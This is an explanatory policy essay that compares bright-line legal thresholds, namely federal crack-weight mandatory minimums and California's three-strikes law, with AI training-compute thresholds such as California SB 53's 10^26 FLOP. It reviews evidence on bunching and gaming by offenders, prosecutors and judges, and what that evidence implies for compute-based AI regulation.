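# Sentencing Cliffs and Compute Thresholds: Do Bright-Line Cut-Offs in AI Law Invite Gaming?

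## What are a sentencing cliff and a compute threshold?

Many laws attach a consequence to a number. U.S. federal drug law often uses weight. Under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, a first offender who traffics in 279 grams of crack cocaine faces 5 to 40 years in prison if nobody died or was seriously injured. At 280 grams, the range is 10 years to life. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, uses the number of arithmetic operations it took to train a model. A general-purpose model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) is a "frontier model", and its developer takes on safety duties that a model trained with slightly fewer would not bring. A gram is about the weight of a paper clip, and users would be unlikely to notice any difference between the two models.

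A *threshold* is the fixed value at which a legal consequence begins. The *measured quantity* is whatever the law counts, such as grams, prior convictions, dollars or training operations. A *cliff*, which economists call a *notch*, is a jump in the consequence at the threshold, so that a tiny change in the facts has a large effect. The *step height* is the size of that jump, in years of prison, money or added duties.

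For crack, the step height is five years on paper, because the minimum rises from five years to ten, but in practice it varies by defendant. The two ranges overlap, so the higher minimum changes nothing for a defendant whom the judge would have sentenced to twelve years anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Mandatory Minimum Sentencing of Federal Drug Offenses* also describes two exceptions to the minimum: a "safety valve" for low-level, nonviolent offenders with little or no criminal record, and relief for defendants who substantially assist the authorities. The full five-year increase falls on a defendant whom the judge would have treated leniently, but who fails the safety-valve test and has no information to offer.

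### Cliffs and slopes

Congress could instead have written a slope, where the punishment rises gradually with the weight. The table compares the actual minimums for crack with a hypothetical slope that also gives 5 years at 28 grams, where the first mandatory minimum begins, and 10 years at 280 grams.

| Weight of crack | Minimum in the statute | Minimum on the invented slope | One more gram adds, in the statute | One more gram adds, on the slope |
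|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 g | 5 years | 5 years | nothing | about 7 days |
| 154 g | 5 years | 7.5 years | nothing | about 7 days |
| 279 g | 5 years | 10 years less a week | 5 years | about 7 days |
| 280 g | 10 years | 10 years | nothing | about 7 days |
| 406 g | 10 years | 12.5 years | nothing | about 7 days |

If sentences rose steadily with weight, a dealer would have the same small reason to carry one gram less at every weight. Under the statute, carrying one gram less helps only at 28 and 280 grams, where it takes years off the sentence.

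Economists have studied cliffs most closely in tax law, which is full of them. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, describes an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim half of their first $2,000 of savings, but only a fifth if their income was $30,001, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600. Slemrod concludes that cliffs, which he calls notches, are inferior to smoother schedules unless they are cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice.

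Slemrod also separates notches in a quantity, like that one, from notches in a characteristic, where the tax depends on the kind of thing being taxed. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, which led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. A compute threshold has elements of both. The number of operations is a quantity, but somebody must first decide what counts as a general-purpose model and which work belongs to its training.

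### What a response looks like in the data

If people react to a cliff, they leave a pattern in the data. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, looked for this pattern in the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each income bracket had its own rate, which applied to the whole income, so crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax on all of it. Far more self-employed people reported incomes just below each cut-off than a smooth distribution would predict, a surplus called *bunching*. Too few reported incomes just above each cut-off, and this gap left by the bunched cases is called the *missing mass*. Finding both matters because a surplus alone might reflect only a preference for round numbers.

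A 2008 reform came close to testing cliffs against slopes. It let wage earners choose an alternative schedule that in effect replaced each jump in the tax bill with changes in the rate on additional income. The bunching just below the old cut-offs and the missing mass just above them disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant bunching at the new points where the rate changed.

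A cliff can create a strong incentive and still have only a modest effect on behavior. Most people near the cut-offs had not reacted. Taxpayers with incomes just above each cut-off could have had more money and more free time by earning less, but about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed in that range did not move. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to taxpayers who misunderstood the tax schedule or paid no attention to it.

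Bunching also does not show how people reached the favoured side of a threshold. A shopkeeper who closes early in the last week of the tax year to earn less is practising *avoidance*, which means lawfully arranging the facts to stay on one side of a threshold. One who leaves a week's takings out of the accounts is practising *evasion*, which means misreporting or hiding the facts. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with wages reported by third parties, and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings. An AI developer can likewise avoid a compute threshold by training a smaller model, or evade it by training a large one and understating the compute used.

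### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers called *parameters*, which training adjusts as the model processes a great deal of data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that AI chips mostly use. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

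There are two ways to work it out. One starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip released in 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. The other way starts from the design of the model, and uses a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

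A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and training then takes about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The rule holds for *dense* models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Take one with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

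6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and a little over a third of California's 10^26. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a March 2024 note by Clark, put the computing cost of reaching the 10^25-operation threshold at about $10 million and the 10^26 threshold at about $104 million, with 50% added for bugs and failed runs. A dollar buys more computation every year, so both estimates apply only to the time they were made.

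Lawmakers chose compute as a stand-in for capability, though nothing special happens to a model at the 10^26th operation. Researchers had found *scaling laws*, regular relationships in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. A developer can also calculate compute easily and estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out computing power can check the figure. Heim and Koessler grant that tests of a model's abilities, or direct estimates of risk, would measure danger better. But those are much harder to carry out, and a regulator who waits for them learns late which models deserved attention. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also spares universities and small firms.

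President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first threshold of this kind in October 2023, at 10^26 operations; President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. In 2024, Hooker questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that fixed thresholds would soon be obsolete, and Heim and Koessler wrote partly in response. Fixed thresholds lose relevance as *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability that a given amount of compute produces, rises. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling compute about every nine months. At that pace, what takes 10^26 operations today would take a quarter as many in a year and a half. Compute also tracks capability less closely than it tracks prediction error. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the skill then appeared rather suddenly at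 around 2 × 10^22 operations, although some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look. They also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it will generally get a less capable and so less risky model. This argument is persuasive for a large cut in compute, but much less so for a small cut from just above the threshold to just below it, which would leave the model almost as capable and outside the filter.

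### The Sentencing Commission's objection

The US Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that writes sentencing guidelines, raised concerns about sentencing cliffs in a 1991 report to Congress on mandatory minimum penalties. *Commissioner John R. Steer Before House Subcommittee* (2000) restates several of the report's concerns, including what Steer, the commission's vice chair, called the "cliff effect". His example was simple possession of crack, as the law then stood. A first offender with 5.0 grams faced at most one year in prison, while one with 5.01 grams faced a minimum of five, so an extra hundredth of a gram added at least four years.

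Another complaint was that mandatory minimums treat unlike people alike, since the leader of a drug ring and a peripheral helper face the same minimum for the same weight. The Commission's own guidelines raised sentences in smaller steps. In 2000 they gave a first offender 63 to 78 months at the weight that triggered the five-year minimum and 121 to 151 months at the ten-year weight, with other ranges in between. In a 1997 study excerpted by Drug Policy Facts, Caulkins and colleagues at the research organisation RAND conceded that any system that sentences by weight must have some steps. They added that guidelines can make the steps smaller, let neighbouring ranges overlap and allow for other facts.

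This objection is about fairness, and it would hold even if no dealer ever weighed a packet with the statute in mind. A cut-off is gamed only when someone anticipates it and changes their behavior because of it.

### Marginal deterrence

Writers have asked since the eighteenth century how a schedule of punishments steers people who do look ahead. Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, first published in 1764, argued that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, nothing deters a person from the greater one when it brings a greater gain. Jeremy Bentham, in *The Rationale of Punishment*, applied the point to burglars. If theft alone and theft with murder bring the same penalty, the law gives thieves a motive to kill, since killing makes the theft easier and improves their chance of getting away. Bentham also applied it to small thefts. If stealing ten shillings carries the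 same punishment as stealing five, then stealing the second five is "an offence for which there is no punishment at all".

The missing element is what economists call *marginal deterrence*, the extra punishment that discourages extra harm. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), an essay first published in 1970, gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and so may as well take $5,000. Stigler proposed that expected punishment keep pace with expected gain. If *p* is the chance that a theft of size *Q* succeeds and *F* is the punishment on capture, then (1 − *p*) × *F* has to rise with *Q* at least as fast as *p* × *Q* does. Otherwise, stealing more always increases the thief's expected gain net of punishment.

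A tiered drug law fails this test over most of its range. Between 28 and 279 grams the minimum stays at five years, so it gives a dealer who already has 30 grams no reason to refuse another 200. The law provides marginal deterrence only at the two cut-offs. Still, neither Beccaria nor Bentham insisted on a perfectly smooth scale. Beccaria thought it enough for a legislator to "mark the principal divisions", and Bentham would have dropped any refinement whose added complexity did more harm than the refinement did good.

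Bentham also answered those who doubted that offenders weigh such things. He wrote that everyone calculates, with more or less accuracy, and the greedy most of all. The Pakistani tax returns suggest that many people calculate inaccurately. A company with lawyers and a computing budget probably calculates more accurately than a street dealer does.

Marginal deterrence applies only partly to AI, because training a large model is lawful and the legislature doesn't want to discourage additional computation. A dealer who stops at 279 grams puts slightly less crack on the street, which is a small part of what Congress wanted. But if a developer stops just short of 10^26 operations, the model is about as risky as it would have been just above the threshold, and the public loses the safeguards the threshold is meant to trigger.

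The two kinds of threshold also differ in who controls the measured quantity. A drug defendant may have little control. Steer explained that the weight accumulates over the whole course of a conspiracy and includes what other members foreseeably did, so a minor helper can cross a threshold because of drugs other people handled. Prosecutors have more control. According to the 1991 report, they did not seek or did not obtain the heavier penalty in 63 percent of the cases where a prior drug conviction made a defendant eligible for it. An AI developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data, and can calculate the total compute before training starts. But a developer gives up some capability by choosing a smaller training run, whereas a dealer gives up almost nothing by carrying a gram less. Comparing the two kinds of threshold therefore means asking who can change the measured quantity,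 in which direction, and what they give up by doing so.

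## How did offenders, prosecutors and judges respond to California's three-strikes law?

California's 1994 three-strikes law bases its threshold on a person's past convictions, and its cliff is much higher than the five-year step for crack. The campaign for the law was started by Mike Reynolds, whose daughter was murdered by a paroled felon in 1992. A first bill failed. Then a man with earlier convictions for kidnapping and sexual assault abducted and murdered twelve-year-old Polly Klaas, and in March 1994 the Legislature passed the law by 63 votes to 9 in the Assembly and 29 to 7 in the Senate. *Career Criminals Targeted*, Goodno's defence of the law, recounts that 72 percent of voters approved a nearly identical initiative that November.

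### What the law did

A *strike* is a prior conviction for a felony on one of two lists in California's penal code. The "violent" list includes murder, robbery and rape, and the "serious" list adds crimes such as burglary of a home. According to *Three Strikes*, a guide from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (Brown and Jolivette, 2005), the original law required courts to double the usual term for any new felony if the person had one strike. If the person had two or more, any new felony brought life imprisonment with a minimum of 25 years. The new felony did not have to be serious or violent, though most other states with such laws required it to be.

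Other rules made the count easy to reach and hard to escape. Strikes never expire, some juvenile offences count, and one incident can produce two strikes. Prisoners with strikes can earn at most a fifth off their time through work and education, where others can earn half. Brown and Jolivette illustrate the effect with typical cases:

| New offence | Earlier convictions | Time in prison before the law | Time under the 1994 law |
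|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary of a home | none | 2 years | 2 years |
| Burglary of a home | one home burglary | 4.5 years | 10.4 years |
| Receiving stolen property | assault on a police officer, home burglary | 2 years | 25 years to life |
| Robbery | home burglary, robbery | 7 years | 25 years to life |

Before 1994, someone with that record could expect to serve five years more for robbery than for receiving stolen goods. Afterwards both crimes carried the same term, so for people with two strikes the law had removed most of the added deterrent against committing a more serious felony instead of a lesser one.

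People could respond to the three-strikes law in three ways. Offenders could obey it by committing fewer crimes, which was the law's aim. They could commit different crimes, either more profitable ones that carried the same penalty or crimes in a state with milder laws. Or officials could relabel the same crime so that it fell on the other side of the line. The last two responses are gaming, because they change the sentence without reducing crime in the way the voters intended.

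### Did offenders commit fewer crimes?

Goodno cites a 1999 FBI article reporting that California's crime had fallen 26.9 percent since the law. But the decline had begun before the law, and crime was also falling in much of the country. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, describes a 1999 comparison of counties by Macallair and Males, who found negligible effects on crime in those that enforced the law strictly.

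A better test needs similar people who face different penalties. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared two groups of people released from California prisons, all of whom had twice been tried for an offence that could count as a strike. The first group was 974 people convicted of two such offences, and the second was 473 people convicted of one such offence and one lesser offence. Helland and Tabarrok argued that a good witness, a weak defence lawyer or a crowded jail could decide the outcome of a case. If so, chance had left similar people facing different penalties.

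Police arrested people with two strikes about 15 percent less often per year than the comparison group. The arrest records covered the whole country, so they included arrests of people who had left California. Helland and Tabarrok then sorted offenders in other states as if California's law had applied to them. In Illinois and New York, which had no such law, the two groups had similar arrest rates. In Texas, which punishes repeat offenders in a similar way, those who would have had two strikes were again arrested less often.

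On this evidence, the deterrent effect is real but small for such a severe threat. Helland and Tabarrok put the average sentence for a third strike at 22 years, compared with a generous estimate of 64 months without it. Arrests fell by about a seventh in response to a sentence roughly four times as long.

Even that may be too high. The people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests on average than the comparison group, 7.6 against 8.5, and had been almost a year older at their first arrest, so they may have been less inclined to crime from the start. One would expect prosecutors and judges to give the second strike to the more dangerous defendants, which would have the opposite effect and hide some of the deterrence. A later reanalysis of the same data found that nearly all of the difference came from drug offences, where arrests were 31 percent lower. For the major crimes in the FBI's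 index, such as robbery and burglary, the difference was 0.3 percent, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Iyengar also objects that the share of cases that went to a jury rose by almost 10 percent after 1994, perhaps because defendants who faced a very long term anyway had little to gain from a plea bargain. If the law changed who went to trial and who won, the outcome of a trial was no longer just luck.

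### Did offenders commit different crimes?

Iyengar used records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. She compared people who had committed the same past crimes in a different order, before and after the law. Among those whose next felony would be a second strike, the chance of offending again within two years of release fell by 9 percentage points, or about a fifth. Among those facing a third strike, it fell by 14 points, or 28 percent.

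Among people facing a third strike who did offend again, the probability that the new crime was violent rose by about 9 percentage points. Robbery and rape made up a larger share of their crimes, and burglary and theft a smaller one. Robbery and burglary have much the same purpose and differ mainly in the use of force, so this shift is roughly what one would expect if offenders had noticed that force no longer added to their punishment.

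Iyengar recognized that the violent share of crime could rise without anyone switching to violent crime. Suppose a group commits 100 crimes, 30 of them violent, and a new law prevents 25 of the non-violent ones and nothing else. The violent share then rises from 30 percent to 40 percent (30 out of 75). Iyengar found that violent crime had also fallen, but by less, and that non-violent offenders accounted for about three-quarters of the total decline. She still thought that some people had switched. For example, more rape charges came with a lesser charge of burglary or theft, which suggests that some burglaries had escalated to rape.

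A more basic problem is that Iyengar assumed every felony after a first strike adds another strike. According to both Brown and Jolivette and Goodno, the statute counts only serious or violent felonies as prior strikes. In her own example, one man commits a theft and then a burglary, and another commits the same crimes in reverse order. She treats the man who started with the burglary as having two strikes, but theft is neither serious nor violent, so each man has one. Many of the people she classed as facing a third strike probably did have two real ones, since she found that their sentences rose sharply after 1994. But her method depends on comparing people whose records differ only in their order, and those people faced the same penalty. We therefore can't safely attribute either the fall in offending or the rise in violence to the law on this evidence.

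The same doubt applies to her estimate of moves to other states. Among people who offended again, the share who did so outside California rose by 6 percentage points for those facing a second strike and by 8.5 points for those facing a third. The two most common destinations were Nevada, which rarely used its own three-strikes law, and Arizona, which, according to Iyengar, had none. Parole figures give some separate support. From 1994 more parolees left California than arrived, reversing the earlier pattern, though the totals don't show why they left. Goodno and Justice O'Connor of the US Supreme Court both count the departures as a success for deterrence. They were a success for California, but crime in the country as a whole doesn't fall when a burglar moves from Los Angeles to Las Vegas and carries on.

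### Did the laws cause murders?

The most serious claim about switching is that three-strikes laws could lead some offenders to kill. A robber with two strikes who already risks life in prison might kill a victim or witness to avoid being identified. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, pointed out that even if this happened rarely, it would show up in homicide statistics. There are about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes, so one extra killing per thousand such crimes would raise homicides by roughly 17 percent.

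Marvell and Moody compared all fifty states from 1970 to 1998, 24 of which introduced or widened a three-strikes law in the mid-1990s. Homicide was falling almost everywhere, but it fell less in those 24 states. After allowing for age, income, unemployment, prison numbers and other factors, they associated the laws with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run. The short-run figure amounts to about 1,400 extra deaths a year. Other crimes showed little or no increase. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, later compared 188 cities between 1980 and 2000. They also found more homicide in cities in states with such laws, and no significant fall in crime.

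There are good reasons to doubt that the laws caused the difference in homicide trends. Between 1990 and 1993, homicide had already risen by 4.4 percent in the three-strikes states while falling by 2 percent elsewhere. Marvell and Moody tested for this earlier divergence in several ways and found that the gap widened markedly once the laws took effect. The result also depends partly on New York, which had no three-strikes law and where homicides fell by 62 percent between 1993 and 1998 for reasons specific to the state. Leaving New York out lowers the short-run estimate to 7 or 8 percent.

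The differences between states are harder to reconcile with the idea that fear of a third strike drove people to murder. If it did, California should have had the largest increase, because it had the harshest law and used it most. It had sentenced 4,468 people under the law by the middle of 1998, while most of the other states hardly used theirs. Yet Marvell and Moody estimate almost no change in California, with a 3 percent rise in one version and a 3 percent fall in the other. Their estimate for Georgia, whose law they ranked second in severity, is also low. They suggest that in these two states deterrence and longer imprisonment prevented about as many killings as the laws provoked, and that offenders elsewhere feared laws that nobody was applying to them. Both explanations could be true, but the data confirm neither. Murder is also not an obvious way to avoid arrest, since police cleared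 66 percent of homicides in 1997 and only 26 percent of reported robberies.

There is fair evidence of a small deterrent effect on offenders, but only weak evidence that those in California gamed the cliff by switching to worse crimes. This may be because a person with two strikes cannot reduce that number and may not know exactly which offences count, whereas prosecutors and judges know the rules well and can change the number of strikes.

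### How officials relabelled crimes

Prosecutors got much of their power from offences called *wobblers*, which they may charge either as felonies or as misdemeanors, a less serious class of crime. There are about 140 wobblers, according to *Third Strikers under Three Strikes and You're Out* (Fiber-Ostrow and Tucker, 2013), including assault with a deadly weapon, receiving stolen property, and the theft of more than $100 worth of chickens, nuts or avocados. Petty theft became a wobbler if the thief had already served time for a theft-related crime. A criminal record could therefore count twice, first by allowing a misdemeanor to be charged as a felony, and then by raising the sentence for that felony to life.

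Prosecutors could charge some offenses, called wobblers, as either misdemeanors or felonies. For a defendant with two strikes, a felony charge raised the possible sentence from at most about a year in jail to 25 years to life. Gary Ewing received the longer sentence for a wobbler, stealing a set of golf clubs from a Los Angeles country club. In 2003 the US Supreme Court upheld his sentence by five votes to four.

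Prosecutors could also reduce the number of prior strikes that counted against a defendant. The law let them ask the court to dismiss a strike "in the furtherance of justice", or they could leave it out of the charges. In *Symbol and Substance*, Sutton (2013) quotes the legal scholars Feeley and Kamin, who write that if a prosecutor ignores a strike "there is no one to complain".

The law's supporters had wanted to take discretion away from judges, whom they thought too lenient, and at first only prosecutors seemed to have the power to drop a strike. On 20 June 1996 the California Supreme Court ruled in *People v. Superior Court (Romero)* that judges could also drop one without a prosecutor's request. Judges could already reduce a wobbler to a misdemeanor, so they now had two ways to avoid imposing a life sentence. Sutton cites 1999 research that found judges used the *Romero* power sparingly.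 Fiber-Ostrow and Tucker add that appeal courts tended to overturn judges who reduced a sentence and support those who refused.

Nobody kept an official count of dismissed strikes. The best figures come from the political scientist Jennifer Walsh, who surveyed district attorneys, the counties' elected chief prosecutors. Brown and Jolivette estimate from her surveys that officials might have dismissed a prior strike in 25 to 45 percent of third-strike cases. That wide range rests on what prosecutors reported about their own offices. Walsh approved of the practice. In Claremont McKenna College's *Report Published by Salvatori Center Examines Three Strikes Law*, an announcement of her 2004 monograph *Tough for Whom?*, she concludes that discretion was preventing overly harsh sentences for less serious offences.

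In *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty*, Bjerk (2005) looked for relabelling in court data from several states with three-strikes laws. He checked whether prosecutors charged people arrested for a crime the law covered with that crime or with a lesser one outside the law. Prosecutors chose the lesser crime significantly more often after the laws took effect. Fiber-Ostrow and Tucker, summarising his results, write that the probability of a misdemeanor prosecution rose by 8 percent for people arrested for a third strike. They presumably mean percentage points, because they also describe such prosecutions as nearly twice as likely. California did not differ significantly from the other states. Prosecutors were less likely to choose the lesser crime for Hispanic defendants, and in some cases for Black defendants.

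The clearest gaming in the record came from prosecutors and judges, who dismissed strikes, rather than from the offenders the law targeted. Brown and Jolivette name these dismissals as one probable reason the prisons filled more slowly than expected. In 1994 analysts predicted more than 100,000 additional inmates by 2003. At the end of 2004 California held about 43,000 people with second- or third-strike sentences, many of whom would have been in prison anyway.

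A prosecutor who relabels a shoplifter's offense as a misdemeanor to avoid a life sentence may be doing justice, but the outcome then depends on the prosecutor's judgment rather than on the number the Legislature chose. Whoever classifies a theft or a training run can move it across a legal threshold without any change in what happened.

Relabelling also worked against defendants. The California District Attorneys Association first opposed the three-strikes law because it restricted plea bargaining, but changed its mind once it saw how much the threat of a strike would help prosecutors obtain guilty pleas. A prosecutor who suspected a robbery could also charge something easier to prove, such as possession of stolen goods, knowing the sentence would be the same. Brown and Jolivette think this happened in some cases, but could not say how many. Of the 7,575 third-strikers in prison at the end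 of 2004, 3,496 (46 percent) were there for a felony that was neither serious nor violent, but some of them had probably done something worse than the record shows.

### Fifty-eight versions of one law

The size of the sentencing cliff varied by county because so much depended on local officials. Kern County, north of Los Angeles, was more than 13 times as likely as San Francisco to send an arrested person to state prison with a strike sentence, according to an analysis by Brown and Jolivette that Iyengar cites. Part of this gap may reflect differences in crimes and criminal records. But Chen's *In the Furtherance of Justice, Injustice, or Both?* compared individual offenders who were eligible for a strike sentence and still found that more conservative counties applied the law more strictly. Offenders were also more likely to receive a strike sentence in counties with larger Latino populations.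 In Chen's view, discretion kept some proportion between crime and punishment but also let politics influence sentencing.

Some district attorneys promised voters they would seek a life sentence for any third felony, while others campaigned on sparing minor offenders. Fiber-Ostrow and Tucker found that the number of people serving life for wobblers (crimes that can be charged as felonies or misdemeanors) and other lesser felonies was related to a county's ideology and finances. Third-strike cases usually went to trial, and trials are expensive.

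Sutton tested how much these responses had weakened the law, using more than 15,000 felony convictions of men in twelve large counties between 1990 and 2004. Feeley and Kamin had predicted in 1996 that officials would praise the law in public and quietly undo its harshest parts, and Sutton's results mostly support this prediction. Officials softened the law considerably, but sentences still became harsher after 1994, particularly in counties with conservative electorates, and Black defendants received longer prison terms.

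### The reform of 2012

Voters narrowly rejected a change to the law in 2004 but approved Proposition 36 in November 2012. It generally reserved the life sentence for people whose third felony was itself serious or violent. For other felonies, a person with two strikes now receives double the usual term, as a person with one strike does. Exceptions include cases where the new offence involves certain sex, drug or gun charges, or where the earlier convictions include murder, rape or child molestation. People already in prison could also ask a judge for a shorter sentence under the new rules, unless their release would endanger the public. The state corrections department counted 8,647 third-strikers in prison in mid-2010. By mid-2013 there were about 6,900.

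The reform restored some of the difference in punishment between lesser and graver crimes. A burglar with two strikes now generally risks a doubled term for breaking into a shop and 25 years to life for breaking into a home, and so has a reason to avoid homes. Wobblers that are not on the serious or violent lists can, in most cases, no longer trigger a life sentence. But there is still a sentencing cliff between crimes on those lists and crimes off them. When prosecutors can choose between a listed and an unlisted charge, their choice still determines, in many cases, whether a defendant faces the harsher sentence.

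## Who changes the numbers when a prison term depends on drug weight?

Drug weight seems harder to relabel than a criminal charge because anyone can weigh the drugs. Congress began tying federal prison terms to drug weight in 1986, initially setting a minimum of five years for 5 grams of crack and ten years for 50 grams. In August 2010, the Fair Sentencing Act raised these thresholds to 28 and 280 grams. This narrowed the gap with powder cocaine, for which the same minimums begin at 500 grams and 5 kilograms. The change also gave researchers an unusual chance to study what happens near a weight threshold once a prison term depends on it.

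### How a court arrives at a weight

Courts often have to estimate the drug weight used at sentencing because police seized only some of the drugs, or none. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Drug Offenses* (2026) gives examples of estimates that appeal courts have accepted. In one case, the judge based the estimate on the number of calls to two drug phones, the average number of calls per deal, and a cautious figure for the amount sold each time. In another, the judge estimated the size of a marijuana crop from the fertilizer the growers had bought. Courts also multiply an average day's sales by the number of days, or divide seized cash by the price of a gram. But one appeal court refused to let a judge project six months of dealing from twelve undercover purchases.

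Judges use most of these estimates to apply the sentencing guidelines, under which they need only find that a weight is more likely than not to be correct. Until 2013, they applied the same standard to mandatory minimums.

The charge also affects how much drug weight counts. As the U.S. Sentencing Commission explains, courts may not add up the drugs from separate counts to reach a mandatory minimum, but they do add up the drugs within a single conspiracy, including what other members foreseeably handled. Four sales of 27 grams each therefore bring no minimum if charged as four crimes, but a five-year minimum if charged as one conspiracy, because the total is then 108 grams.

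Prosecutors influence most of the steps that determine the official drug weight. They choose the charges, decide which informants and witnesses to rely on, and help the probation officer who writes up the facts for the judge. The defence can dispute the figure and the judge can reject it, but the dealer who held the drugs has little say in the official total.

### A go-between and 88 grams

Congress wanted to punish drug dealers according to their rank in the trade, and used drug weight as a proxy for rank. In *United States v. Dossie*, Gleeson (2012) quotes Senator Robert Byrd, who said in 1986 that the ten-year minimum was for "the masterminds who are really running these operations" and that the amount of drugs would identify them. The five-year minimum was for mid-level managers.

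Gleeson, a federal judge in New York, sentenced Jamel Dossie to five years in prison. Dossie was a young drug user who, four times in 2010, carried money to a supplier and brought crack back to a buyer, who was a police informant. He earned about $140 in all. The four sales came to 9.4, 15.6, 29.6 and 33.5 grams. Two of them passed the 28-gram threshold, by 1.6 and 5.5 grams, a result Gleeson called "a deadly serious game of grams". The conspiracy charge added all four sales together, for a total of 88.1 grams.

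The minimum applied only because prosecutors had cited it in the indictment, which they did not have to do. When Gleeson asked why they had, the prosecutor mentioned other factors and, when pressed, hinted at a link to a gang. Prosecutors did not have to prove that link, because the drug weight alone determined the sentence. Even without the minimum, the advisory guidelines suggested 57 to 71 months, but Gleeson wrote that he would have gone below that range and might have offered Dossie drug treatment instead of prison.

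Dossie's case was not unusual. In the 2011 fiscal year, more than 74 percent of crack defendants faced a mandatory minimum, but judges found that only 5.4 percent had a leading or managing role. Gleeson also showed that the proxy fails in both directions. A man who organizes a dozen teenagers to sell cocaine around a school escapes both minimums if police stop him before he has sold half a kilogram. An addict who is paid $300 to watch a pier while others unload a boat full of cocaine can face the minimum meant for kingpins. Gleeson asked the Attorney General to have prosecutors use the minimums only against defendants whose leading role they could prove.

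### The cases at 280 grams

Tuttle (2025), an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, used the 2010 change in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* to measure how often someone adjusts the weight to fit the law. An ordinary bunching study estimates how many cases would lie near a threshold if the threshold didn't exist, usually by drawing a smooth curve through the cases on either side. Tuttle could instead look at the same weight in earlier years, when it had no special importance. In this *difference-in-bunching* method, the excess at the threshold is the share of cases there after the change minus the share before it.

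The method works well at 280 grams because that isn't a round number. Most thresholds for other drugs are round amounts such as 100 or 500 grams, where cases cluster even for drugs with no threshold there. Before 2010 there was no cluster in the range around 280 grams, although dealers who trade in ounces might have caused a small one, since ten ounces is about 283 grams.

Tuttle's data cover 50,273 federal crack cases from 1999 to 2015, all involving less than one kilogram. The table shows the share of cases in each range before the change and how far it moved afterwards.

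| Weight at sentencing | Share of cases, 1999–2010 | Change in 2011–2015, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 g | 7.1% | −0.5 |
| 60–100 g | 12.4% | −0.8 |
| 100–280 g | 19.0% | −1.3 |
| 280–290 g | 0.5% | +3.3 |
| 290–470 g | 4.4% | +0.4 |
| 470–600 g | 2.1% | +0.3 |
| 600–1,000 g | 2.5% | +0.7 |

The share of cases between 280 and 290 grams rose from about one in 200 to nearly one in 26. Declines in the share of cases between 50 grams and the 280-gram threshold add up to 80 percent of that rise, although the margin of error runs from roughly half of it to all of it. The share above 290 grams did not fall.

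The mix of crack cases was also changing in ways that had nothing to do with the 280-gram line. The share of cases between 5 and 28 grams, for example, fell by more than seven percentage points. Tuttle acknowledges that nobody can trace an individual case from its old place in the distribution to its new one. But a general drift towards heavier cases would not produce a spike ten grams wide starting exactly at 280 grams.

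### Who moved them?

Dealers' behavior probably doesn't explain the excess of cases at 280 grams. A dealer who knew about the threshold would stay just below it, so cases would cluster at 270 grams instead. Black and Hispanic defendants account for most of the excess, but surveys found no increase in drug use or selling among Black and Hispanic respondents.

Police could have caused the excess by timing their arrests or by having informants order slightly more than 280 grams. Tuttle checked this by comparing records from successive stages of a case. According to his *Online Appendix*, the share of crack seizures between 280 and 290 grams fell after 2010, from 0.04 to 0.02 percent in local police records and from 0.10 to 0.04 percent in Drug Enforcement Administration records, which include undercover purchases. In federal prosecutors' case files, the share rose from 0.4 to 8.2 percent. More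 than half of those files lack a weight, which inflates the figure. If every file without a weight lay outside the range, the share would still have risen from 0.2 to 2.6 percent.

Tuttle found the same bunching in cases that only federal agencies had investigated. This suggests that the bunching did not arise just because state authorities began sending their larger cases to federal court.

That leaves the prosecutors, most of whom did nothing unusual. Among those with at least ten drug cases after 2010, about 30 percent had more cases at 280–290 grams than the old rate would predict. Prosecutors had so few cases each that a single case in that range was usually enough to put one in this group. Tuttle therefore also used two methods that allow for chance, which gave estimates between 22 and 30 percent.

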